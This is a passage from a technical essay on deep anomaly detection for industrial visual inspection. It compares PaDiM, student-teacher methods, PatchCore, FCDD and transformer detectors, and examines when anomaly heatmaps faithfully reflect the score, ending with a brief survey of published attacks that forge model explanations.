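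Striped cloth shows the advantage of comparing features instead of pixels. Suppose a row of four pixels has the values (0, 1, 0, 1). If the cloth lies one pixel to the left, the values become (1, 0, 1, 0), and if a stain has smeared the stripes, they become (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5). The squared pixel distance from the original row is 4 for the harmless shift and only 1 for the stain. If each row is instead described by its mean brightness and the mean absolute difference between neighbouring pixels, the original and shifted rows both give (0.5, 1) and the stained row gives (0.5, 0), so the distances are 0 and 1. A real network learns hundreds of features, but they help in the same way. They also share a weakness with these two features, which can't detect a flaw that consists only of the stripes starting on the wrong thread.

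In *PaDiM*, Defard, Setkov and colleagues (2020) trained a variational autoencoder on MVTec AD and used its pixel errors as anomaly maps. These maps reached an AUROC of 74.4%, computed over individual pixels rather than whole images. PaDiM's feature-distance maps reached 97.5%.

Using learned features does not guarantee a better map. In *Uninformed Students*, Bergmann, Fauser and colleagues (2019) stored 5,000 normal feature vectors for each category and scored every patch by its distance to the nearest one. This method's PRO score, which averages how much of each defect the map covers at a range of thresholds, was 0.640, where 1 is perfect. An autoencoder that compared pixel windows with SSIM scored higher, at 0.694. The gain from learned features depends on how well the detector represents what is normal, and the main designs do this differently.

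### Students that learn only normal images

Bergmann and colleagues' own method uses a frozen network, the teacher, and three further networks, the students. The students have the teacher's architecture but start from different random weights, and they learn to output the teacher's feature vectors on normal images only. On a defect the teacher still produces a feature vector, but the students have never practised on anything like it and tend to get it wrong, each in its own way. If $y$ is the teacher's (normalised) vector at a pixel, $\mu_i$ the output of student $i$, and $\bar\mu$ the mean over the $M$ students, the map combines two quantities:

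$$e = \|\bar\mu - y\|^2 \qquad v = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\|\mu_i\|^2 - \|\bar\mu\|^2$$

The error $e$ measures how far the students' average output is from the teacher's, and the variance $v$ measures how far the students are from one another. If each feature is a single number, students that output 1.9, 2.0 and 2.1 for a teacher's 2 give $e = 0$ and $v \approx 0.007$. If they output 1, 2 and 3 for a teacher's 5, then $e = 9$ and $v \approx 0.67$. The detector rescales both by their typical values on held-back normal images and adds them. Its PRO score was 0.857, compared with 0.640 for the stored vectors at the same patch size and with the same teacher's features.

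The method fails wherever the students match the teacher on a defect, as an autoencoder fails when it copies one. Batzner, Heckler and König (2023), in *EfficientAD*, found that adding normal training images can make this worse, because the student gets better at imitating the teacher in general. To counter this, they train the student only on the 0.1% of feature values that it currently gets most wrong, so that training does not continue on values it already predicts well. They also add a random ImageNet image to each training step and penalise the student's outputs on it, pushing them towards zero, so that the student does not learn to imitate the teacher on images of things other than the product. The anomaly map is the squared difference between student and teacher, averaged over the features at each location.

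Deng and Li (2022), in *Anomaly Detection via Reverse Distillation from One-Class Embedding*, withhold the image from the student altogether. The teacher compresses the image into features, a bottleneck compresses those further, and the student has to rebuild the teacher's features from this short code, starting with the most abstract layer. They avoid the shortcuts between matching layers that such networks often have, since these would pass the defect's features straight to the student. At each layer $k$ the map is

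$$M^k(h,w) = 1 - \frac{f_T \cdot f_S}{\|f_T\|\,\|f_S\|}$$

where $f_T$ and $f_S$ are the teacher's and student's vectors at row $h$ and column $w$. The detector enlarges the maps of the different layers to the size of the image, adds them up and smooths the result. Because the formula compares only the directions of the vectors, it gives (1, 1) and (9, 9) a distance of zero. A defect that makes a feature vector longer without turning it leaves no mark at that layer.

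### A normal range for every position

PaDiM does not train a second network. It assumes that every photograph shows the product in the same position, so that the cell in row $i$ and column $j$ always covers the same part of it. From the $N$ normal images it collects $N$ feature vectors for that cell and computes their mean $\mu_{ij}$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma_{ij}$, which records how much each feature varies and which features vary together. In a new image, let $\delta$ be the difference between the cell's feature vector and $\mu_{ij}$. The cell's score is the Mahalanobis distance

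$$M = \sqrt{\delta^T\,\Sigma_{ij}^{-1}\,\delta}$$

and the highest score in the map is the image's anomaly score. As *Continual Visual Anomaly Detection on the Edge* (2026) explains, the inverse covariance makes a deviation count for more where normal images vary little. Take two unrelated features with variances of 4 and 0.04. A deviation of 1 adds a distance of 0.5 if it is in the first feature and 5 if it is in the second. A plain residual map makes no such allowance.

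With few training images, part of the covariance has to be assumed. In PaDiM's smallest version each vector has 448 numbers, but the toothbrush category of MVTec AD has only 60 training images, so the vectors can vary in at most 59 directions. The covariance matrix then has no inverse, so PaDiM adds 0.01 to every variance. In the other 389 directions the assumed variance is 0.01, and a deviation of 1 counts as a distance of 10. This constant, which is not estimated from the toothbrush images, can therefore determine which cells turn red.

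Defard and colleagues also found that most of the 448 numbers are dispensable. Keeping a random 100 lowered the PRO score only from 90.8% to 90.5%, while keeping 100 directions chosen by principal component analysis lowered it to 85.7%. Principal component analysis keeps the directions in which normal images vary most, but a defect tends to stand out in directions in which normal images hardly vary.

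### PatchCore: a memory of normal patches

*Towards Total Recall in Industrial Anomaly Detection* (Roth, Pemula and colleagues, 2021) returned to the idea of storing normal feature vectors and measuring the distance to the nearest one. Its detector, PatchCore, selects the features and the stored vectors more carefully than the earlier attempt did.

PatchCore takes its features from a WideResNet-50, a CNN with four blocks of layers. It uses the second and third blocks because the output of the last is coarse and specialised in ImageNet's categories. For an image of 224 × 224 pixels, the second block outputs a grid of 28 × 28 cells and the third a grid of 14 × 14. PatchCore averages each cell's vector with those of its eight neighbours, enlarges the coarser grid to 28 × 28 and combines the two. This gives 784 patch vectors per image, each representing a square of 8 × 8 pixels.

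The memory bank $\mathcal{M}$ starts out as all the patch vectors of all the normal images. *Training-Free Human-in-the-Loop Anomaly Detection via Memory Bank Correction* (2026) puts this at some 200,000 vectors for a typical category. Many are near duplicates, so PatchCore looks for a smaller bank $\mathcal{M}_C$, called a coreset, that leaves no normal patch far from its nearest entry:

$$\mathcal{M}_C^* = \arg\min_{\mathcal{M}_C \subset \mathcal{M}}\ \max_{m \in \mathcal{M}}\ \min_{n \in \mathcal{M}_C} \|m - n\|$$

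An exact solution would take far too long, so the program builds the bank one entry at a time, always adding the vector farthest from those it has already chosen. This helps keep rare but normal patches in the bank. Suppose the vectors are single numbers, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2, 1.3 and 5.0, and the bank can hold two. The greedy rule always keeps 5.0, but a random pair omits it six times in ten, and the heatmap would then show a false anomaly on every sound part with a 5.0 on it. On MVTec AD, keeping 1% of the vectors lowered the image AUROC only from 99.1% to 99.0% and cut the time per image from 0.6 to 0.17 seconds.

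For a new image, the distance of each patch vector $p$ is $d(p) = \min_{m \in \mathcal{M}_C}\|p - m\|$. Let $p^*$ be the patch with the largest distance, $s^*$ that distance, and $m^*$ the bank entry nearest to $p^*$. The image's anomaly score is

$$s = \left(1 - \frac{e^{\|p^* - m^*\|}}{\sum_{m \in \mathcal{N}_b(m^*)} e^{\|p^* - m\|}}\right) s^*$$

where $\mathcal{N}_b(m^*)$ holds the $b$ bank entries around $m^*$, with $m^*$ among them. The factor in brackets is larger when $m^*$ is an isolated entry, on the reasoning that a patch whose best match is itself a rarity is more suspicious. Take $b = 3$ and $s^* = 2$. If the three entries lie at distances of 2, 2.1 and 2.2 from $p^*$, the factor is 0.70 and the score 1.40. If they lie at 2, 4 and 5, the factor is 0.96 and the score 1.93.

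The map uses the plain distances $d(p)$, without this factor, so the two images in the example could show equally red spots and still get different scores. PatchCore puts the 784 distances back in their places, enlarges the grid to the size of the image by interpolation and blurs it with a Gaussian of width $\sigma = 4$ pixels. The difference between the map and the score is small enough that many people regard such maps as faithful by construction, since both come from the same distances.

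PatchCore's maps reached a pixel AUROC of 98.1% and a PRO score of 93.5% on MVTec AD, compared with a PRO score of 92.1% for PaDiM. With a threshold tuned on the test images, PatchCore misclassified only 42 of the 1,725 images. Unlike PaDiM, it can match a patch to a normal patch from any position, so it does not flag a part for being slightly misaligned, and the images can differ in size. However, a normal-looking patch in the wrong place may also match perfectly and be missed.

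Unlike the other designs, a memory bank lets an inspector who doubts a red cell compare it with the normal patch that matched it most closely, because each entry comes from a known place in a known normal image. Some later versions average over several entries, so the inspector compares the cell with a small group. *Training-Free Human-in-the-Loop Anomaly Detection via Memory Bank Correction* uses the nine nearest entries so that one unrepresentative entry has less influence.

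### Transformers and text prompts

Since about 2023 many detectors have replaced the CNN with a vision transformer, which cuts the image into square patches, turns each into a vector called a token, and in every layer updates each token with a weighted mixture of all the others. The most popular are DINOv2 and its successor DINOv3, which Meta trained on very large collections of unlabelled images. The designs above need few changes to work with transformers. AnomalyDINO, by Simon Damm and colleagues, fills a memory bank with DINOv2 tokens from as few as one normal image. Dinomaly, by Jia Guo and colleagues, rebuilds the features of a frozen transformer from a bottleneck, much as reverse distillation does, and randomly switches off parts of the bottleneck during training so that the decoder does not learn to copy defects.

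DINOv2 and CNN features complement each other. *Training-Free Logical and Structural Anomaly Detection via Calibrated Fusion* keeps a separate PatchCore bank for each, because DINOv2 tokens tend to smooth out fine texture that the CNN preserves. On visible damage such as scratches and contamination, removing the DINOv2 bank lowered image AUROC by 4.2 points, and removing the CNN bank lowered it by 1.6.

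WinCLIP, which Jongheon Jeong and colleagues introduced in 2023, needs no normal images. It uses CLIP, a pair of networks that turn pictures and captions into vectors so that a picture lies close to its caption. WinCLIP slides a window over the photograph and compares the window's vector $f$ with the vectors $t_+$ and $t_-$ of phrases for a flawless and a damaged object. The score is

$$\frac{e^{f\cdot t_-/\tau}}{e^{f\cdot t_+/\tau} + e^{f\cdot t_-/\tau}}$$

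where $\tau$ is a small constant. With $\tau = 0.01$, similarities of 0.26 to "damaged" and 0.24 to "flawless" give a score of 0.88, so a slight preference becomes a bright red patch. Such a map records which phrase fits better, and different wording would produce a different map. It holds no information about what this factory's normal parts look like unless someone adds normal images for comparison.

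### Results on the harder dataset

By 2025 the best detectors were often less than a percentage point apart on MVTec AD, too little to rank them. *The MVTec AD 2 Dataset* (Heckler-Kram, Neudeck and colleagues, 2025) therefore introduced a harder collection of more than 8,000 images of eight products, including transparent vials, overlapping walnuts, very small defects and changes of lighting. None of the detectors tested in the paper reached an average PRO score of 60%. MVTec keeps the defect masks of two test sets on its own server, so researchers cannot tune their detectors on them.

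Two yearly competitions have since used it. The leading entries in 2025 included *SuperAD* (2025), which uses a memory bank of DINOv2 features, and *RoBiS* (2025). RoBiS and a third entry, ISVL, built largely on INP-Former, a transformer that extracts prototypes of normal content from the test image itself and marks whatever it cannot rebuild from them. For the 2026 competition, *SuperADD* (Roming, Lehnerer and colleagues, 2026) extended SuperAD with DINOv3 and had the best results in the paper's comparison. The table gives pixel F1 scores in percent, which measure how well the pixels a detector marks match the hidden masks.

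| Detector | What the map measures | Lighting as in training | Mixed lighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| PatchCore | distance to stored CNN features | 3.7 | 3.4 |
| EfficientAD | student–teacher difference | 15.4 | 8.0 |
| SuperAD | distance to stored DINOv2 features | 47.8 | 43.2 |
| RoBiS | features not rebuilt from prototypes | 51.0 | 46.5 |
| ISVL | features not rebuilt from prototypes | 53.8 | 51.4 |
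| SuperADD | distance to stored DINOv3 features | 57.4 | 54.4 |

PatchCore's maps may be better than its F1 score of 3.7 implies, because F1 is computed from a yes-or-no mask and a badly placed threshold can give a good map a low score. Competition entrants put much of their effort into setting the threshold. Roming and colleagues take the 95th percentile of the distances on held-back normal images and multiply it by 1.3 to 1.5, which they found more reliable than using a higher percentile. Some of the gap between PatchCore and SuperADD therefore probably comes from the thresholds and the clean-up, and the rest from better features.

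The averages hide large differences between products. SuperADD scored 88.5 on fabric but 11.6 on cans, where the defects are barely visible. With mixed lighting, the score on cans fell to 0.4. SuperADD also often missed thin scratches, a single hair in fruit jelly, and missing parts such as the contents of an empty vial.

The shape that an operator sees may also include pixels whose distances are below the threshold. After applying the threshold, SuperADD closes gaps along lines in 16 directions, so that a broken scratch becomes one stroke, but keeps only pixels whose distances are at least 80% of the threshold. It then fills every enclosed area, regardless of the distances inside. A ring of high distances therefore becomes a solid disc, even if the distances in the middle are normal.

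### What one cell of the map measures

The colour of a cell shows the distance between the feature vector at that location and a model of normal vectors. That vector depends on the cell's receptive field, a region larger than the pixels under the cell, so the cell can turn red because of something elsewhere in that region.

A convolutional layer with a 3 × 3 window lets each cell depend on its immediate neighbours. Each further layer extends this reach, and layers that shrink the grid extend it faster. In the WideResNet-50 that PatchCore uses, the receptive field, calculated layer by layer, is roughly 90 pixels wide after the second block and more than 260 after the third. The input image is 224 pixels wide, so a cell that stands for 8 × 8 pixels can, in principle, depend on the entire image.

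Distant pixels within a feature vector's theoretical reach may matter little in practice, so Batzner and colleagues computed how strongly a vector in the centre of the grid responds to a small change in each input pixel. In the CNNs that PatchCore uses, the vector depended on distant parts of the image. The researchers concluded that a defect in one place could trigger anomalous features far away, but they gave no figure for the share of a cell's score that comes from outside the cell, and the response to tiny changes may differ from the response to a real defect. EfficientAD avoids these long-range effects with a teacher of four convolutional layers, in which each vector depends only on a patch of 33 × 33 pixels.

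In a transformer, every token can use information from every other token from the first layer on, so its features can depend on the whole input. SuperADD shrinks its images and processes them in overlapping squares. Each cell is about 26 pixels wide in the original photograph, but its features can depend on a square 1,024 pixels wide.

Some of the spreading is deliberate. Suppose one vector in a PatchCore grid is 9 units from normal and all the others are exactly normal. After PatchCore averages each vector with its eight neighbours, nine cells are each 1 unit from normal. The map shows a uniform square of 24 × 24 pixels, even though eight of its nine cells lie over intact surface, and the final blur widens the square further. The red halo an inspector sees around a pinhole comes from this averaging. The autoencoder in the three-pixel example similarly put part of its residual on intact pixels.

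The size of the receptive field also decides which defects a map can show. Bergmann and colleagues trained their students with three sizes and got these PRO scores:

| Receptive field | Wood | Transistor | Mean of 15 categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 × 17 pixels | 0.943 | 0.540 | 0.866 |
| 33 × 33 pixels | 0.929 | 0.611 | 0.900 |
| 65 × 65 pixels | 0.725 | 0.701 | 0.857 |
| All three combined | 0.911 | 0.666 | 0.914 |

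When a small scratch fills only a corner of a large receptive field, the feature vector describes mostly intact surface, so the student networks predict it well and the scratch can be missed. A small field may overlook larger faults. On a drug capsule, the 17-pixel version outlined a fine scratch accurately but had trouble with a missing imprint, because each small patch of blank capsule looks ordinary. A blue cell therefore means only that the detector found nothing unusual at one scale.

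A large distance is a weaker sign of an anomaly when normal patches differ widely from one another. Jin, Tang and Zhu (2026), in *Semantic-Deviation—Anchored Multi-Branch Fusion for Unsupervised Anomaly Detection and Localization*, tested detectors on coal conveyor belts, where the task is to find stray wood, netting or metal. Lumps of coal and waste rock lie in random heaps, so a normal patch can look unlike every stored patch, while a dust-covered plank can look much like coal. The established detectors did much worse there than on factory parts. Jin and colleagues kept a PatchCore-style comparison for fine texture, but added a model of what belt and coal look like as objects and an estimate of how much each patch contributes to how anomalous the whole scene is.

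## Fully convolutional scoring and the case for faithfulness by construction

In a PatchCore map, the anomaly score comes almost entirely from the highest cell, and a cell can turn red because of pixels far away from it. Liznerski and colleagues built a one-class detector, Fully Convolutional Data Description (FCDD), whose score is the sum of the whole map and whose map entries each depend only on a limited patch of the image. The argument that such a heatmap must be faithful, because it consists of the same numbers as the score, is nearly right for FCDD. But it depends on conditions that many popular detectors do not meet, and the way a heatmap is displayed can make it unfaithful even when the detector meets them.

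### A network that outputs a map

The networks in earlier one-class detectors usually ended in fully connected layers, where every output depends on every input, so no part of the output corresponded to a place in the image. FCDD uses only convolutions, normalisation and downsampling layers, so its output is still a grid laid out like the image.

For MVTec AD the network takes an image of 224 × 224 pixels and outputs a grid $\phi(X)$ of 28 × 28 numbers, each with a receptive field of 62 × 62 pixels. The early layers come from VGG11, a CNN trained on ImageNet, and stay frozen. Training adjusts only two convolutional layers on top of them. FCDD then applies a function called the pseudo-Huber loss to every number separately:

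$$A(X) = \sqrt{\phi(X)^2 + 1} - 1$$

An output of 0 gives 0, an output of 1 or −1 gives 0.41, and an output of 10 gives 9.05. For small outputs the function behaves like half the square, and for large ones like the absolute value. An output of 10 therefore counts about 22 times as much as an output of 1, compared with 100 times if the outputs were squared.

The array $A(X)$ is the anomaly map, and the anomaly score is the sum of its entries, $\|A(X)\|_1$. No entry is negative, so a normal-looking region cannot cancel out an abnormal one.

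### Training on confetti

The training set needs some anomalous images. Where there are no real ones, Liznerski and colleagues paste coloured blobs, which they call confetti noise, onto normal images. (For tasks such as recognising one class of small photographs among ten, they use unrelated photographs as anomalies.) With $y_i = 0$ for a normal image and $y_i = 1$ for an anomalous one, and with $a_i$ for the average entry of the map of image $X_i$, training looks for the network weights $W$ that solve

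$$\min_W \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \left[(1-y_i)\,a_i - y_i \log\left(1 - e^{-a_i}\right)\right]$$

On a normal image the loss is the map's average entry, so training pushes the map towards zero. On an anomalous image the loss is 2.35 when the average entry is 0.1, 0.46 when it is 1, and 0.05 when it is 3, so training pushes the entries up.

The loss depends only on the map's average. A map with 784 ones has the same average as a map with a single entry of 784 and zeros everywhere else, so the loss does not specify where the red should go. The network learns the location indirectly, because patches of intact carpet appear both in the normal images, where training pushes their entries down, and around the blobs in the confetti images, where training pushes them up. The upward push is $1/(e^a - 1)$ times as strong as the downward push, where $a$ is the average entry of the confetti image's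 map. If both kinds of image are equally common, the upward push is stronger until $a$ reaches $\ln 2$, about 0.69. Beyond that point, the entries for intact patches sink back towards zero and the score has to come from the blobs.

Bertoldo and Decencière (2022), in *[Reproducibility Report] Explainable Deep One-Class Classification*, repeated most of the FCDD experiments and counted the use of confetti images as a weakness. Training treats the whole confetti image as anomalous although most of its pixels are normal, and the blobs also land on the background, where no real defect would be.

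If a few real defects with masks are available, FCDD can learn the location directly. The objective then rewards high values inside the mask and penalises values outside it. This matters when reading the map of a semi-supervised FCDD, because the model was trained to agree with masks, at least on the types of defect included in training.

### Results on MVTec AD

An operator wants a heatmap the size of the photograph, and without masks there is nothing from which a network could learn to enlarge a 28 × 28 map. Liznerski and colleagues use a fixed rule instead. Each entry has one pixel $c_j$ at the centre of its receptive field, and the influence of the other pixels falls off with distance from that centre, roughly along a Gaussian curve. So FCDD draws a Gaussian bump around each centre, as high as the entry, and adds up the bumps. Up to a constant factor, the heatmap at pixel $p$ is

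$$H(p) = \sum_j A(X)_j\; e^{-\|p - c_j\|^2 / 2\sigma^2}$$

*CutPaste* (2021), a detector that scores overlapping squares of 32 × 32 pixels, enlarges its 57 × 57 map in the same way.

With confetti alone, FCDD reached a pixel AUROC of 0.92 on MVTec AD, averaged over the 15 categories. With one labelled defect of each type (one to eight images per category), it reached 0.96. On a scale of 100, Bertoldo and Decencière's averages were within 0.2 and 0.4 points of these, respectively, and no category was off by more than 2 points. In their runs, the labelled defects raised the score on tile from 91.4 to 98.5 and on wood from 86.9 to 92.0, but made no real difference on bottles and capsules.

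Liznerski and colleagues said that FCDD exceeded the state of the art. Bertoldo and Decencière ranked the methods within each category and found that an older autoencoder method had a better average rank than the version of FCDD trained on confetti. By then at least five newer methods had also reported averages above 98%. Bertoldo and Decencière also noticed that on some categories, such as carpet, accuracy on the test images peaked early in training and then declined, which a factory could not detect without defective parts to test on. On hazelnuts the network was often near its best after a few passes through the data, which suggests that much of its accuracy comes from the frozen ImageNet layers.

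There is little reason to choose FCDD for its accuracy today, but it remains interesting as the clearest example of a detector that needs no separate explanation method.

### Why the map ought to be faithful

The argument for faithfulness by construction is that the score is the sum of the map's entries, and each entry depends only on a known region of the image. On this argument, each entry shows how much its region contributed to the score, and the heatmap displays these entries.

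People often apply the same reasoning to detectors that compute their score from a map in some other way, so each step is worth checking against the detectors in use.

### When the score is a maximum

Many detectors score an image without summing its map. *SimpleNet* (2023) trains a small network to tell normal features from artificially disturbed ones and, like PatchCore, uses the highest entry in the map as the score. Others average only the highest entries. *Adversarially Robust Few-Shot Anomaly Detection with Vision Foundation Models* (Khan and Krawczyk, 2025) studies a detector of the AnomalyDINO type, whose score is the mean of the highest 1% of patch distances.

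Suppose a metal part has two defects, each covering four patches on a map of 784. Patches score 0.90 in the first defect, 0.88 in the second, and 0.10 everywhere else. Suppose also that repairing a defect lowers its patches' scores to 0.10 and leaves the other scores unchanged.

| Score | As found | First defect repaired | Second defect repaired | Both repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
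| Mean of the top eight | 0.89 | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Sum | 84.72 | 81.52 | 81.60 | 78.40 |

The heatmap is the same in all three rows. With the maximum, repairing the first defect lowers the score only from 0.90 to 0.88, although the score came from that defect. Repairing the second defect leaves the score unchanged, although its red spot looks just as bad. Someone who tests the detector by painting out one spot at a time would conclude that neither defect matters, when either one alone is enough to raise the alarm.

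The effects of the two repairs add up as they should, since they lower the sum by 3.20 and 3.12 separately and by 6.32 together. But the defects supply only 7.12 of the 84.72. The rest comes from hundreds of pale blue patches, and an inspector will not guess from the heatmap that they account for more than nine tenths of the score. FCDD's training counters this by pushing normal entries towards zero. Comparing the sum over the red area with the total shows how well this works on a particular product.

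### Which pixels an entry depends on

In FCDD's main network for MVTec AD, neighbouring map entries are eight pixels apart and each has a receptive field 62 pixels wide, so a single pixel away from the edges lies in the fields of about 60 entries. If a speck of dirt produces the entries 2, 5 and 2 in a row of the map, cleaning it off lowers the score by 9, although the reddest entry is only 5. The outer two entries are red because the speck lies off-centre in their fields, and the surface at their own positions may be intact. The entries add up exactly to the score, but they therefore don't show how much each pixel contributes.

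We also can't divide an entry between two things in the same receptive field. If two specks would each produce an entry of 1 alone but 4 together, there is no correct way to split the 4 between them.

This gets worse with a larger receptive field. When Liznerski and colleagues widened the field from 53 to 243 pixels on MVTec AD, the pixel AUROC fell from 0.88 to 0.75. A 243-pixel field is wider than the image, so although each heatmap entry still depends on a known region, for the middle entries that region is the whole image.

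*CFLOW-AD* (2021) points out that the part of a receptive field that matters in practice has no sharp edge, so the patch that an entry describes has no exact size. EfficientAD's small receptive fields do set a strict limit on the patch, but Batzner and colleagues also added an autoencoder that compresses the whole image into 64 numbers, to catch faults such as a surplus cable. The autoencoder's part of the map has no such limit, and the final map combines both parts.

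The same difficulty exists in classifiers. *Interpretability Benchmark for Evaluating Spatial Misalignment of Prototypical Parts Explanations* (Sacha, Jura and colleagues, 2023) examines networks that classify an image by comparing parts of it with stored examples and display the matching part as a heatmap. The networks compute these maps in one of their last layers, so a highlighted region often depends on pixels outside it. Sacha and colleagues call this spatial explanation misalignment and propose measures of it and a way to compensate for it.

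Transformers are the hardest case because mixing information between tokens does more than blur it. *Vision Transformers Need Registers* (2023) reported that large, thoroughly trained transformers use some patch tokens to store information about the whole image, and that these tokens lose information about their own patches. The remedy was to add extra tokens, called registers, to store the image-wide information instead. According to *Vision Transformers Need More Than Registers* (2026), registers reduce the number of abnormally long token vectors but do not remove the cause of the errors in the patch features.

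Ma, Garg and Lucey (2026), in *Vision Transformers Need Separated Local and Global Information Processing*, used 100 photographs to trace the process through the layers of DINOv2. DINOv2 has a summary token that collects information about the whole image, and patch tokens can read from it. The affected background patches began to read from it heavily around layer 13. By layer 15 the summary token supplied about 40% of the weight in their updates, and a few layers later their vectors became abnormally long. When Ma and colleagues prevented the patches from reading the summary token, the average length of the affected vectors fell from 523 to 124, while that of ordinary background patches fell only from 54 to 49.

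None of these studies tested an anomaly detector. A memory bank built from DINOv2 features will contain such tokens from normal images, so a token that holds the same global information in every image would match one in the bank and stay blue. But a patch of plain background that holds a summary of the whole scene could turn red because of a fault on the other side of the picture, and the heatmap would not distinguish this from a stain on the background.

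### What an entry leaves out

If the score is the sum of the map's entries and the receptive fields are small, an entry of 3 means that its region added 3 to the score. The entry does not show whether the region is dirty, scratched or the wrong shade, so two parts with identical maps may need different repairs.

*Explainable Deep Convolutional Multi-Type Anomaly Detection* (2025) partly addresses this by extending FCDD. It replaces the last layer with one that has a separate output channel for each type of anomaly, so the network produces one heatmap for scratches, another for contamination and so on. The sum of each heatmap is the score for that type, and an operator can identify the type by seeing which map is red. However, training needs examples labelled by type, and the network has no heatmap for a kind of damage that nobody labelled.

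Each entry in the map measures a contribution relative to zero, but an inspector usually wants to know why this part scored higher than other parts. Suppose the rim of a bottle always produces an entry of 0.5 because rims are hard to model. That entry contributes to the score of every bottle, including the good ones, so it doesn't explain why a particular bottle set off the alarm. To explain that, the engineer would have to subtract the typical map of normal bottles.

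### How a normal part turns red

People rarely look at the array of 784 numbers itself. They usually see a heatmap made by smoothing, enlarging and colouring it, and none of these steps affects the score.

The width $\sigma$ of the Gaussian bumps is a free choice. If an entry of 1 has only zeros around it, the heatmap at the centre of the next cell, eight pixels away, reaches 14% of the peak with $\sigma = 4$ pixels and 80% with $\sigma = 12$. At the larger width, the inspector sees a broad red patch over surface that added nothing to the score. On MVTec AD, Liznerski and colleagues raised the pixel AUROC from 0.86 to 0.92 by changing only the smoothing width, with the network, entries and scores unchanged. The gain in localisation accuracy therefore came from a step that has no bearing on what the detector used, and finding the best width requires masks.

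Smoothing can also change which spot looks worst. Suppose the score is the maximum cell value, set by a single cell of 0.90 whose neighbours are all 0.10, while elsewhere a three-by-three block of cells all have 0.88. Averaging each cell with its eight neighbours reduces the lone cell to 0.19 but leaves the centre of the block at 0.88, so the heatmap highlights the block and barely shows the cell that determined the score. SimpleNet, for example, takes its maximum before smoothing.

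Colour scaling can mislead even more. To display a map, a program has to turn its values into numbers between 0 and 1. In FCDD's case it subtracts the smallest value $m$, divides by a high percentile $q$ of the result, and cuts off everything above 1:

$$I(p) = \min\left(\frac{H(p) - m}{q},\ 1\right)$$

Liznerski and colleagues scaled some of their heatmaps image by image, taking $m$ and $q$ from each image alone. This brings out the most anomalous area of each image. But a flawless part might have values from 0.01 to 0.05, with 0.04 at the 97th percentile, while a badly scratched part has values from 0.01 to 6.01, with 2.01 at the 97th percentile. Every pixel above 0.04 becomes full red in the first heatmap, and every pixel above 2.01 does in the second. Both heatmaps therefore show 3% of their pixels, or about 1,500, in the strongest colour, as would the heatmap of any other image scaled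 this way. The cut-off also hides the difference between 2.01 and 6.01, so a minor blemish and the main defect may look equally serious.

Using one scale for all images solves most of this. An engineer can take $m$ and $q$ from a set of images that includes both normal and defective parts, and print the score beside the heatmap.

In *An Improved Anomaly Detection Model for Automated Inspection of Power Line Insulators* (2023), FCDD's heatmaps agreed well with the masks of discoloured patches on the insulators' disks, but they also marked other places on the disks, including on healthy insulators. The paper describes these marks as spurious and as an open problem. If the marks are red because the heatmap's values there are large, the heatmap is correctly showing that the detector responds to something on healthy disks. If they are red because each image was scaled separately, the detector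 may not have this problem. The colours alone can't distinguish the two cases, so it helps to check the heatmap's values before blaming the detector.

### What still holds

With small receptive fields and access to the numbers, something fairly strong remains, and it is possible to prove it. Changing the pixels in a region $R$ of the image affects only the entries whose receptive fields touch $R$. None of these entries can fall below zero. If $X'$ is the image after the change, then

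$$\|A(X)\|_1 - \|A(X')\|_1 \;\le \sum_{j\,:\,\text{field } j \text{ touches } R} A(X)_j$$

In words, no repair of a region can lower the score by more than the total of the entries within reach of it.

The factory with the scratched parts and the June date stamps could use this. Suppose the stamp and the scratch are far enough apart that no receptive field touches both. The entries whose receptive fields touch the stamp add up to 30, those whose fields touch the scratch add up to 10, and the alarm threshold is 20. Painting out the scratch cannot bring the score below 30, so the engineers know, without altering any images, that the detector would flag this part even without the scratch. They cannot be sure that a March stamp would stop the alarm, because the sum gives only the largest possible drop and the new stamp could produce high entries of its own.

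For a detector that uses the maximum, the corresponding rule is that repairing a region cannot bring the score below the highest entry that the region does not affect. For the metal part with two defects, that entry is 0.88. In a transformer, or a convolutional network with a receptive field of 243 pixels, any region can affect most or all of the entries. The rule then allows a repair to remove nearly all of the score, which makes it useless for these models.

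I think faithfulness by construction is best understood as a limit on what each region can have contributed. The limit is tight when the receptive fields are small and gradually loosens as they grow, until it rules out nothing.

### Can someone forge such a map?

Liznerski and colleagues conjectured that FCDD's explanations would be less vulnerable to manipulation than explanations computed after the fact, because FCDD ties the explanation directly to the score. They left the analysis to future work.

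They had in mind an attack from *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (Anders, Pasliev and colleagues, 2020). The paper proves that for any classifier there is another with the same outputs on all realistic data but almost any explanation one likes. The attack works on explanations that use gradients, the rates at which the output changes with each input. In the paper's example, a bank's model decides on loans with a weight of 0.9 on the applicant's gender and 0.1 on income, and these weights reveal the discrimination. The bank then adds the tax paid as a third input. Tax is always 0.4 times income, so $0.4 \times \text{income} - \text{tax}$ is zero for every real applicant, and the bank can add 1,000 times this quantity to the model without changing any decision. The weights become 0.9 for gender, 400.1 for income and −1,000 for tax, so gender looks negligible. Images leave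 far more room for this, because real photographs fill only a tiny part of the space of possible pixel arrays, and training does not determine how the model behaves in directions that lead out of that part.

The trick does not carry over to FCDD, whose map consists of output values rather than gradients. Changing the map requires changing those outputs. An attacker who preserves only the score could still try to move the map's high values elsewhere, since many maps have the same sum. But a map entry cannot respond to a defect outside its receptive field, so the attacker can move the high values only by about the width of a receptive field. This argument is based on FCDD's design, and no published study seems to have tested it by attacking FCDD and an after-the-fact method side by side.

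Later work bears on parts of the conjecture. The weakness of after-the-fact methods is well established, and *On the Effectiveness of Explanation-Aware Adversarial Training* (Hahnemann, Noppel and colleagues, 2026) starts from it to study defences. *Discriminative Feature Attributions* (2023) comes closer to comparing after-the-fact methods with an alternative. It trained classifiers so that their gradients always pointed to an uninformative block in the top left corner, with no loss of accuracy. This made gradient maps useless, along with Grad-CAM, a popular method that builds a heatmap from the gradients at a late layer. The paper's own explanations, which come from adapting the model itself, stayed much the same.

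Other results are less encouraging. Baniecki and Biecek (2025), in *Birds look like cars*, attacked classifiers that have explanations built in. One identifies bird species by comparing parts of a photograph with stored image patches. When they replaced all the stored patches with pieces of cars, the accuracy of the best version fell only from 87.2% to 85.7%. They also trained a skin-cancer classifier to switch its diagnosis when a small pattern appeared in a corner of the image, while still showing nearly the same explanation. The attack succeeded in more than 80% of cases.

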